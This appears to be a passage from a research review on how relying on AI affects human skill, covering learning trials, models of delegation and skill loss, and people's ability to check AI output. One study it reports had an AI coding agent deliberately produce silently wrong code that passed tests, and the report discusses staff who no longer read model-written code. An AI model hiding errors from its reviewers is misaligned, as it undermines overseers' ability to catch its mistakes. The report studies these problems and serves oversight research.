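As in the Trio trial, the loss was concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, people who asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the group that had no assistant. Both groups had practised without help, so the difference probably reflects the kind of people who choose not to use an assistant. The same self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers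 and those who asked for hints.

### School pupils with two kinds of tutor

Researchers can avoid self-selection by assigning the kind of help each learner gets. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, in an experiment described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The mathematics practice took place over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version with input from teachers that gave hints rather than answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes.

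Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than the textbook group, but 17 percent worse in the exam without AI. Pupils who used the guarded tutor did 127 percent better in practice and about the same as the textbook group in the exam.

This is the firmest evidence that the kind of help matters, because the pupils did not choose which kind they got. The guarded tutor prevented the harm and greatly improved pupils' results in practice, but it brought no measurable gain in what they could do alone. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. A teacher relying on practice marks or pupils' own accounts would have had no warning of the exam results.

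### Competitive programmers over several years

The trials lasted from 15 minutes to a few classes. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a rating.

Yao starts from a simple model in which a learner's unaided skill, *z*, depends on practice effort, *e*, and AI use, *a*:

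*z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), with *L*(0, *a*) = 0.

The second part means that a learner who makes no effort gains no skill, however much AI they use. Yao also assumes that AI makes each unit of effort more productive, so a learner who keeps practising gains more skill with AI than without it. Two people can then submit equally good AI-assisted programs while one is learning quickly and the other is learning nothing.

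Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from practice records, looking for users who solved more problems at the first attempt and made fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed this pattern more strongly had smaller rating gains. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

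Some users had also reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among these finalists, the link between the pattern and rating gains was weaker and could be due to chance. In one of the contests, among finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were on higher-scoring teams, though this result fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI select people who use it to practise more effectively and exclude those who let it do their practice.

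The study's main weakness is its measure of AI use, because programmers may also need fewer attempts when they have improved or chosen easier problems. The shift in practice did not closely follow the release of either GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT. The rated contests on Codeforces were unsupervised, so the ratings may also reflect AI help. The study is consistent with the trials, in which the effect of AI depended on whether people kept thinking for themselves, but its results don't establish that AI caused the slower progress. If AI was the cause, its effect was modest, reducing the gain by 6 percent.

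### When AI help has taught people

Some people who learned a skill with AI have later performed it better unaided than people who learned without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy under supervision, three with detection software and three without. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors found at least one adenoma in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more serrated lesions (12.5 against 7.1 percent).

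The trainees still did much of the work themselves, moving the camera and inspecting the bowel, while the software immediately alerted them to spots they should look at again. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect more thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did spend longer withdrawing the camera, nine minutes compared with eight, but the researchers had no timing for 38 percent of the procedures.

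This study included 6,000 patients but compared only three doctors with three others, without random assignment, so it is less conclusive than the number of patients suggests. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. A five-point difference could easily come from which three people happened to train with the software.

Yao cites research which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move.

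AI can also teach by explaining. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT on mathematics problems improved by 17 percent, while those who had no help improved by about 2 percent. This was an easier test for AI than the experiment in Turkey, where pupils without AI still had their textbooks and notes.

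Prior knowledge may matter as much as the kind of help. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers randomly gave some of 133 American patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. By the end, the tool had improved the quality of drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had been given the tool did better than those who had never had it. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter that covered an earlier version of the paper.

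On the unaided task, junior lawyers who had used AI did no better or worse on average than juniors who had not, so the trial doesn't show that AI generally held them back. Their scores were more spread out, though, with more good and more poor results. Juniors may not know enough to tell why a suggestion is good or bad and learn from it, as an experienced lawyer can. Google funded the study, and 42 of the 133 lawyers did not complete it.

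People can do better unaided work after using AI without having gained skill. In National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, researchers describe their trial with about 100 American law students. Some students used AI to draw together a set of legal sources, then applied those sources to a client's problem without AI. They did better on the problem than students who had not used AI at all. The article attributes this to better groundwork. The students may have understood the law better, or they may only have had better material to work from.

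People's own accounts are similarly ambiguous. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers (Choudhuri, 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*), 37 percent described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. The new work may show only that they can do more with AI's help. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of non-technical consultants who could do data science tasks with AI but did not keep that ability without it.

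### Apprenticeship at work

Researchers can pay people to spend an hour learning, but most junior staff have to learn while producing work that someone is waiting for. They have usually started with routine tasks that a senior colleague didn't want to do.

A machine can disrupt this arrangement even if the junior never uses it. In 2019 the management researcher Matt Beane published an account of trainee surgeons in hospitals that had introduced surgical robots. According to Yao's summary, the robot let the expert at the console control the procedure with less help from a trainee. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found alternatives. These robots made no decisions, but AI can also reduce the need for a beginner's help. A partner in a law firm who can get a research memo from AI in minutes has less reason to ask a junior lawyer for one.

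Law firms are already worried that junior lawyers will miss out on practice because of AI. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026) describes a report based on interviews with 16 senior leaders of large commercial firms. Junior lawyers used to develop judgement by reviewing documents and doing large volumes of research, and AI now does much of that work. The researchers were more concerned that juniors would move on to difficult work before they could properly question what AI produced. Cline (2026) similarly argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that drafting and research are part of how lawyers acquire expertise, as well as services they sell.

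Much of the evidence about juniors' skills consists of opinions. Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers’ judgement* (2026) covers a survey of nearly 900 British lawyers by LexisNexis, a supplier of legal research tools. Deep legal reasoning was named as a skill gap among junior lawyers by 72 percent, and checking sources by 69 percent. Only 2 percent thought AI strengthens learning. These figures cannot show that juniors have become worse without comparable answers from before AI, when lawyers might also have complained about juniors' reasoning.

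Medical trainees have taken up AI faster than their teachers have prepared them for it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of trainees used AI tools and 97.1 percent had received no formal instruction in AI. They also describe a junior doctor who submitted a flawless AI-written patient note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it, a problem a supervisor could not have seen from the note alone.

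Not all the lost work was valuable training. In Legal 500's *AI Is Changing How Lawyers Learn. That Can Be A Good Thing* (2026), a lawyer argues that some of the work juniors struggled with never built judgement, and that firms could use the time saved for feedback and practice exercises. That is plausible. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, people without AI were slowed by details of Python unrelated to Trio, so the researchers supplied hints for those details in the main trial. Those without AI still learned more. A law firm could do something similar, but it would first need to know which routine tasks its juniors learn from, and neither the interviews nor the survey measured that.

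### Fewer junior jobs

Juniors who are not hired also miss the chance to learn on the job. The 100 largest American law firms hired 4,613 new law graduates in 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before, according to Realtid's *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI*. The Signal cites Stanford research on payroll records that found a 19 percent employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. The Brookings Institution commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) attributes the fall in junior hiring to AI taking over the routine work that once trained experts.

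Hiring figures alone cannot show that AI is reducing junior posts at law firms. Daily Maverick's *AI is shifting the landscape for legal graduates trying to learn* (2026) reports that the overall employment rate of Americans who finished law school in 2025 was the second highest on record, helped by a smaller graduating class. Retha Beerman, who manages knowledge and training resources at a South African law firm, told the newspaper that AI could be a "red herring". Firms also cut junior posts to improve their reported profits, and lose simpler work when clients give it to their own legal staff. Remote work gives the remaining juniors fewer chances to learn from colleagues.

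Whatever the cause, a smaller intake takes years to affect the supply of experts. The graduates of 2025 will count as experienced in 2032 by the seven-year threshold in Autor's trial. If a firm is short of experienced lawyers that year, it can recruit them from competitors, as many already do. Realtid reports that nearly half of the associates (lawyers below partner level) hired in 2025 came from another firm. Such hiring can fill one firm's vacancies, but it doesn't add to the number of experienced lawyers.

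## How delegation and skill loss can reinforce each other

In most of the trials, researchers decided who could use AI and for how long. At work, people and their managers decide, and they have good reason to delegate more of a task when AI does it better than they do. But people who delegate more practise less, so their unaided performance falls. The gap between their performance and the AI's then widens, even if the AI hasn't improved, which gives them more reason to delegate.

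An analyst who checks contracts about as accurately as an AI system might delegate a third of them to it. If the lost practice makes the analyst slightly less accurate than the AI, the analyst may then delegate half. Conversely, an analyst who keeps most of the contracts may improve enough to outperform the AI, and then has reason to take some back. Two analysts who start with nearly equal skill could therefore end up differing widely in skill and in how much they delegate.

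Economists and computer scientists have written several mathematical models of this loop. The models help identify which assumptions produce the loop, but they are not evidence that it happens.

### How skill follows practice

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, describe the change in a worker's skill with one equation:

d*S*/d*t* = *κ*[*S̄*(1 − *u*) − *S*]

Here *S* is the worker's current skill, and d*S*/d*t* is how fast it changes. *S̄* is the worker's potential, the skill they would reach by always working unaided. The delegation level, *u*, runs from 0 to 1, and *κ* sets how quickly people learn and forget.

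Skill moves towards a steady state of *S̄*(1 − *u*), so someone who delegates 30 percent of the work ends up with 70 percent of their potential skill. If *κ* is 0.3 a year, the gap between current and steady-state skill halves every 2.3 years, whether skill is rising or falling.

This equation alone contains no loop. If the delegation level is fixed, workers with the same potential all end up with the same skill, wherever they started. A loop appears only when the delegation level depends on skill, and in this model that link runs through what the worker produces:

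output = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

The first term is the work done alone, and the second is the work done with AI. *α* is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, *β* measures how much the worker's own skill adds to assisted work, and *γ* makes each additional bit of AI use less productive.

When *β* is above 1, skill is worth more in assisted work than in unaided work, so skilled workers gain most from AI and use it most. Heavy use lowers their skill, which gives them less reason to use AI and so limits further skill loss. When *β* is below 1, the least skilled workers gain most, so they delegate more. Delegating lowers their skill further, which leads them to delegate even more.

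If this second effect is strong enough, a workforce splits permanently. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start below about a third of their potential eventually delegate everything and lose all their skill, while those who start above it end up working without AI and reach their full potential.

### The augmentation trap

A decision-maker can know that AI erodes skill and still sensibly choose to use it. Output rises immediately, while skill declines over years, so anyone who gives less weight to later years, including the workers themselves, may judge the early gain worth a lower final output. Caosun and Aral call that lower final output "steady-state loss".

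In what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap, someone else decides how much work the worker delegates to AI, and the worker's lifetime total, discounted at the worker's own rate, ends up lower than it would have been without AI. A manager who will leave in a few years benefits from the early gain, while the worker is left with less skill for the rest of their career.

Their example compares a manager who expects to stay about three years with a worker who is planning for ten, and gives the final delegation level and skill for each. The other figures in the table come from solving the same model for a worker who starts at full skill, with *γ* set to 1. Solving it this way reproduces the published figures.

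| Who sets the delegation level | Final delegation level | Final skill | Output at first | Final output | Worker's lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Worker, ten-year horizon | 14% | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 102.5 |
| Manager, three-year horizon | 26% | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 100.7 |
| Manager, two-year horizon | 30% | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.91 | 99.1 |

With the three-year manager, the worker ends up producing 6 percent less than without AI, but the early gains narrowly outweigh the later losses, so the worker is not in the trap as Caosun and Aral define it. The worker does fall into the trap with a two-year manager.

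The answer also depends on whether skill has value to workers beyond what it produces for their current employer. They may want it because they can take it to another job, or because they like understanding their work. Caosun and Aral represent this value by adding *ωS* to the worker's payoff. In the three-year example, the worker falls into the trap if *ω* is as little as 0.04, meaning they value having the skill at 4 percent of what they could produce with it unaided. Portable skills surely have some such value, but the paper doesn't estimate how much, and a small difference can change whether the worker falls into the trap.

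### Two people who start almost alike

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, do without a decision-maker who plans ahead. In their model, people compare their own results with the AI's and delegate more whenever the AI's are better. Two equations describe this:

d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

d*p*/d*t* = *k p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θₐ*)²]

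The person's unaided skill is *θ*, the delegation level is *p*, and the AI's skill is *θₐ*, all between 0 and 1.

In the skill equation, the learning term is (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*), so people learn more when they keep more tasks and have more left to learn. The forgetting term, Δ*pθ*, grows with the delegation level and with the amount of skill a person has to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor *θ*(1 − *θ*) keeps skill between 0 and 1 by slowing all change near either end.

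The delegation equation compares the person's error with the AI's, each measured as the squared distance from perfect performance. When the person's error is larger, the bracket is positive and delegation rises; when it is smaller, delegation falls. The constant *k* (*κ* in the paper) sets how quickly people adjust.

Suppose first that an employer fixes the delegation level. Skill settles where learning equals forgetting:

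*θ* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

With Δ = 2 and half the tasks delegated, skill settles at 0.5/1.5, or one third of its maximum. With 10 percent delegated, it settles at 0.9/1.1, or about 82 percent. As in Caosun and Aral's equation, the starting skill level doesn't affect where skill settles.

When people adjust their own delegation, these resting points disappear. The only stable outcomes left are full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. There is one balance point between them, where the person is as good as the AI and learning offsets forgetting. Even a tiny disturbance there can send the person towards one of the stable outcomes.

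A boundary runs through the balance point. People whose initial delegation level is above it eventually lose their skill, and those who start below it reach full skill. The boundary rises with skill, so a modest amount of delegation can put a beginner above it, while an expert has to delegate a lot.

If the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2, the balance point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. Two hypothetical people both start at the AI's skill level, but one delegates 30 percent of tasks and the other 37 percent.

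For the person who delegates 30 percent, learning is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and forgetting is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. Skill rises slightly above the AI's, so this person takes back some tasks. The extra practice raises skill further, and in the long run this person reaches full skill. For the person who delegates 37 percent, learning is 0.315 and forgetting is 0.37. Skill falls below the AI's, so this person delegates more, practises less, and in the long run has no skill left.

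If both had kept their delegation levels fixed, they would have ended at about 54 and 46 percent of maximum skill. The loop widens that small gap to the largest possible. This is path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on where people began as well as on the conditions they face.

### Why better AI enlarges the low-skill region

A better AI outperforms more people, and everyone it outperforms has a reason to delegate more. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of only 11 percent. A person who starts at a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30 percent moves toward full skill with the weaker AI, but toward complete delegation with the stronger one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI never raises the delegation level that separates these two outcomes, whatever the person's skill.

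A better AI can also hide the loss for longer. A learner who is worse than the AI gets better results at first by using it, but someone who practised alone would eventually overtake them. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, this can happen much later when the AI is very capable.

However, a better AI also makes the low-skill outcome less harmful. When a person delegates everything, the work is as good as the AI's, so the error score is 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.04 if it is 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi count even 0.04 as a long-run loss because they assume that a person practising alone would eventually become perfect.

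That assumption fails for any task where AI is better than a person could ever become. Delegating everything then gives the best output, and the lost skill matters only if the organisation has another use for it, such as a fallback. The model leaves out such uses. It also represents an AI with uneven results only by its average performance, so it cannot estimate the loss on a day when the AI stops working.

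### How much depends on the assumptions

Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations partly because they could solve them, and they describe the factor *θ*(1 − *θ*) as a modelling choice rather than a finding about how people learn. They also tried versions with a different measure of error, two skills instead of one, or people who overestimate the AI. The same two outcomes appeared in each version, although several of these results come from simulations rather than proofs.

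The most important variation lets people learn from the AI's work while they delegate, as the trainee endoscopists may have done, which raises skill in the low-skill outcome above zero. If learning from the AI is as strong as forgetting, people who delegate everything settle at half the AI's skill. A worker in *Managing the Human Fallback* also keeps some skill even when a firm stops involving them altogether. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model rules out AI that builds skill.

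Every version also keeps the rule that people delegate more whenever the AI does better. In practice, workers may not notice a small difference, or their employer may not let them act on it. Changing a workflow also costs money, which could stop a small AI advantage from starting the loop.

The models differ on whether people can recover. In Caosun and Aral's model, skill returns once unaided practice resumes. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes that people need some existing ability, along with mentors and routines, to rebuild the rest. Below a certain threshold, their ability to deal with unfamiliar problems keeps shrinking even after the AI is removed. With Battu's illustrative values, that threshold is below 5 percent of maximum capacity, so people would have to lose almost all of this ability before reaching it.

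*The enrichment paradox* (2026) also describes a dependence that removing the AI cannot undo, because in its equations learning depends on the capability a person still has. But in the same equations, any remaining capability can grow once delegation stops, so only a person with none left would be unable to recover. People also relearn quickly in experiments on skill decay, which suggests that most experts could recover.

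Few of the numbers come from data. Battu says the figures are not calibrated, and Huang and Vishnoi use invented results to show how to fit their model. Caosun and Aral's rate of 0.3 a year implies slower forgetting than Tatel and Ackerman found, but experts probably forget more slowly than the newly trained people in those experiments.

The Japanese endoscopists provide a rough check on Caosun and Aral's equation. With that rate, the equation would predict a 30 percent loss of skill after three years if their delegation level had been 50 percent, but their unaided detection did not decline. The doctors still moved the camera and searched for growths themselves when the software was on, so their delegation level may have been lower, and the result doesn't refute the equation. It does show how hard it is to quantify delegation when AI assists with a task without taking it over.

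*The AI Skill Trap* calibrates its model to an economy in which AI learns from workers' past actions. Workers in the model end up in two groups, one highly skilled and one completely dependent on AI. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff and forecasts output losses of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. The forecast depends partly on how fast AI takes over experts' knowledge, and Catrinescu had no measurement of that rate.

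In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model how much effort people make and find a similar split between skilled and unskilled workers. In their model, AI can raise output at every skill level and still lower average output, because it moves more people to the lower levels. The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that skill suffers when AI replaces practice or effort.

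Even if AI prevents learning by doing, it does not necessarily reduce skill. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) also make this assumption in their model of a researcher who chooses between a quick project and a longer one that brings a larger reward later. They find that AI can still lead the researcher to acquire more skill overall.

### Evidence for each half of the loop

Researchers have much better evidence that delegation lowers skill than that lower skill increases delegation. The evidence that delegation lowers skill includes the experiments of Liu and colleagues and the Turkish school trial. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI, and varied the cost of asking it for help. People asked more often when the cost was lower, which supports the idea that they respond to what AI offers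 them. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, but because people chose whether to ask, weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask.

Findings conflict on whether less skilled people delegate more. Catrinescu cites a study in which an AI coding tool significantly raised output only among junior developers, because senior developers used it less. In another study Catrinescu cites, experienced developers accepted more of the suggestions from AI agents than less experienced developers did, but fewer of those from tools that complete a line of code. In Caosun and Aral's terms, *β* may be below 1 for one tool and above 1 for another, so the loop could reinforce itself with the first and correct itself with the second.

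These studies compare different people, so they do not show whether someone who loses skill then delegates more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that they became less confident about solving problems without AI. Losing confidence might well lead people to delegate more, but they can lose confidence without losing skill.

Calculators are a partial counterexample. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. A simple version of the loop would predict that pupils delegate all arithmetic and lose the skill, since calculators have always been better at it than they are. One likely reason this didn't happen is that teachers decide when pupils may use calculators, so delegation doesn't depend only on performance.

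### What would confirm or refute the loop

A proper test of whether delegation and skill loss reinforce each other would track how much the same people delegate, and how well they work without AI, over months or years. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies last a single session, and that the longer ones track trust and reliance but not whether people can still reason independently. Huang and Vishnoi add that researchers should choose at random which tasks people do without AI. If people choose for themselves, they may pick the easy ones and seem more skilled than they are.

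If delegation and skill loss reinforce each other, differences between people should grow over time. Those who start above the estimated boundary should delegate more and lose skill, while those who start below it should delegate less and gain skill. For people near the boundary, a short delay in getting access to AI, or some required practice without it, should change which of these happens. A better AI should move some people across the boundary.

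Huang and Vishnoi's account would be weakened if early reliance on AI had no effect on later skill among people who started with equal skill, or if a change in the AI's ability did not move the boundary as they predict. If everyone with the same delegation level ended up with the same skill, that would fit ordinary deskilling without a feedback loop.

Battu proposes an experiment in which people reach the same final amount of AI use by different routes. Half might start with heavy use and cut back, while the others start with light use and increase it. If only current use matters, the two groups should eventually perform equally well on new tasks without AI. At Caosun and Aral's rate, half of any gap would remain after 2.3 years even with no threshold or trap, so the researchers would have to check whether the gap was closing.

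None of these designs isolates the effect of skill on delegation, the part of the loop with the least evidence. An employer could test it by giving some new staff, chosen at random, several weeks of unaided training before everyone gets the same AI and is free to use it. If the loop is real, the trained group should delegate less at first and still delegate less a year later.

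## Whether people can check work they can no longer do

People who delegate most of a task to AI often still have to check the result. A common argument is that they can't check it without the skill to do the task themselves. To notice an error, a reviewer has to know where errors are easy to miss, which people learn largely by doing the work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, for instance, programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind in debugging. If this argument is right, an organisation becomes less able to catch a machine's errors as it relies on the machine more.

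### Programmers and hidden errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail. In the other two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. To find these silent errors, participants had to read the code closely, compare it with the requirements or run their own tests.

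Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 percent. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI tools made no measurable difference. This suggests that people who write code better also review it better, though even advanced programmers left more than 40 percent of the errors unfixed. But the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who rated their own skill. It also compared different people, so it doesn't show that someone who loses skill becomes a worse reviewer.

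People usually didn't suspect they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although the repair itself may account for some of the difference.

How carefully people looked seems to have mattered a great deal. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent errors in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, which came after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions had done. Their programming skill can hardly have improved that much within one session. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, but it fits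 with the idea that a single good result is enough to make a reviewer relax.

### Watching a system that is usually right

Psychologists use the term automation complacency for weak monitoring of an automated system. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines a complacent operator as one who checks the system less often than they should and misses failures as a result. Both experts and novices do this, and it is more likely when the system is reliable. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

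Part of the problem is that people cannot pay close attention to rare events for hours. They also stop expecting failures. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to trust them too much, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. People may even let an error in front of them pass if fixing it is a nuisance. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort.

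Complacency doesn't necessarily make the overall result worse. Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. An alert reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors lets 40 through. If a better system gets only 10 wrong and a complacent reviewer catches 20 percent of them, 8 get through. The manager sees fewer errors, even though the reviewer now catches only 2 instead of 60. But if a new type of invoice caused the better system to get 100 wrong, the complacent reviewer would let 80 through, twice as many as the alert reviewer did.

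### Reviewers who never find out who was right

Reviewers could correct their habits if they learned the outcome of each case, but they often don't learn it. Management researchers de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, used a mathematical model to study what they call verification bias. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a machine's recommendation. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right about that patient only if the biopsy is done.

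Suppose the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor, who sees nothing suspicious, overrules it. The machine may have been right, but without a biopsy the doctor doesn't find out, so their opinion of it stays the same. A doctor who distrusts the machine therefore collects less of the evidence that might change their mind. The doctor also learns nothing when they accept a recommendation not to do a biopsy, even if the patient has cancer.

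According to *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, such a doctor may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never deciding to ignore it. The doctor may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. People may therefore keep overruling a better machine even if they have no built-in dislike of machines, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin.

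The model may understate how much doctors learn, because some missed cancers are diagnosed later. But the delayed diagnosis may reach a different doctor, or come too late for the first doctor to connect it with the original decision. The same lack of feedback could keep doctors from noticing their own loss of skill, since they don't order biopsies for the patients whose cancers they overlook. Software reviewers have a similar problem when they reject a change, because they never see whether it would have worked.

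### What AI companies report about their staff

Engineers at AI companies review a lot of AI-written work, and some have described how this affects their skills. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Many still checked Claude's output, particularly when the work was complex or important.

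Some employees worried that their skills were fading. One said that engineers who track down a difficult fault themselves also learn how the whole system works, and that this happens much less when Claude goes straight to the fault. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. One employee worried more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about being unable to do the work alone. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something clever but dangerous, as a talented junior engineer might, and that it took experience to recognise the problem.

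Other employees were relaxed about losing skills. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could regain them if necessary. Another sometimes worked through a problem themselves to stay sharp, even though Claude could easily have solved it. These accounts show that experienced engineers disagree, but not how many have lost skill. Participation was voluntary, the answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic didn't test anyone without AI.

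A year later, some researchers had largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. It also quotes another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said that staff had to ask one copy of a model to read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. Bodkin and colleagues chose these quotations to support their case for more oversight, so the quotations may not be typical.

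The companies' own figures are weak evidence of how well staff understand the work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That shows they were still steering the agents, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can intervene because a result looks wrong without understanding the code. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026. By Anthropic's definition, a person still supervises and approves such work, but they could do so without understanding it.

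Reviewers also have more to read. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. This may be partly because the code needs less comment, or because AI checks leave less for people to point out. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, review and security had become the bottlenecks. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, her team uses AI for a first review and sends code that affects security or legal risk to human experts.

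### Why losing the skill may not matter

People can often check work that they couldn't have produced. Building a school timetable without clashes may take days, but anyone can check a finished one for clashes in an hour. Anthropic's employees said they preferred to give Claude tasks that take much less effort to check than to do. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that AI explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, though in other experiments explanations increased over-reliance.

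Software can do some of the checking too. A formal proof states every step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the checker doesn't need to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore treats mathematical proofs and formally verified code as work that people can delegate without trusting the AI. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

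AI systems can also review work that has no formal proof. For its 2026 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini model. STOC's *Experimental Program* described the tool as a way to find technical mistakes before submission. An AI reviewer's attention does not lapse as a person's does, but it may share the blind spots of the system it reviews. If two copies of a model misread a request in the same way, the second may approve the first one's mistake.

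People have also lost skills that they could do without. Communications of the ACM mentions the archers and scribes whom gunpowder and printing put out of work. Anthropic's engineers made a closer comparison with programming languages. Early programmers managed the computer's memory by hand, but modern languages do this automatically, and most programmers no longer understand it in depth. One engineer argued that people who worry about getting rusty are assuming that coding will go back to how it was before AI.

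This comparison is only partly convincing. A programming language does a narrow, well-defined job the same way every time, so few programmers need to check its work, but an AI agent given a request in English has to guess what the person meant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* similarly suggests that AI may differ from earlier tools, which stored information and did calculations but left people to compose their own ideas. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with little evidence so far.

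There is better evidence that people don't need to be expert coders to get good results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People in software jobs achieved a verified success in 34 percent of the sessions that produced code, and people in other jobs in 29 percent. Knowledge of the problem mattered more, with novices at the task succeeding in 15 percent of sessions and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 percent. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working grasp of a subject may be enough to direct an agent.

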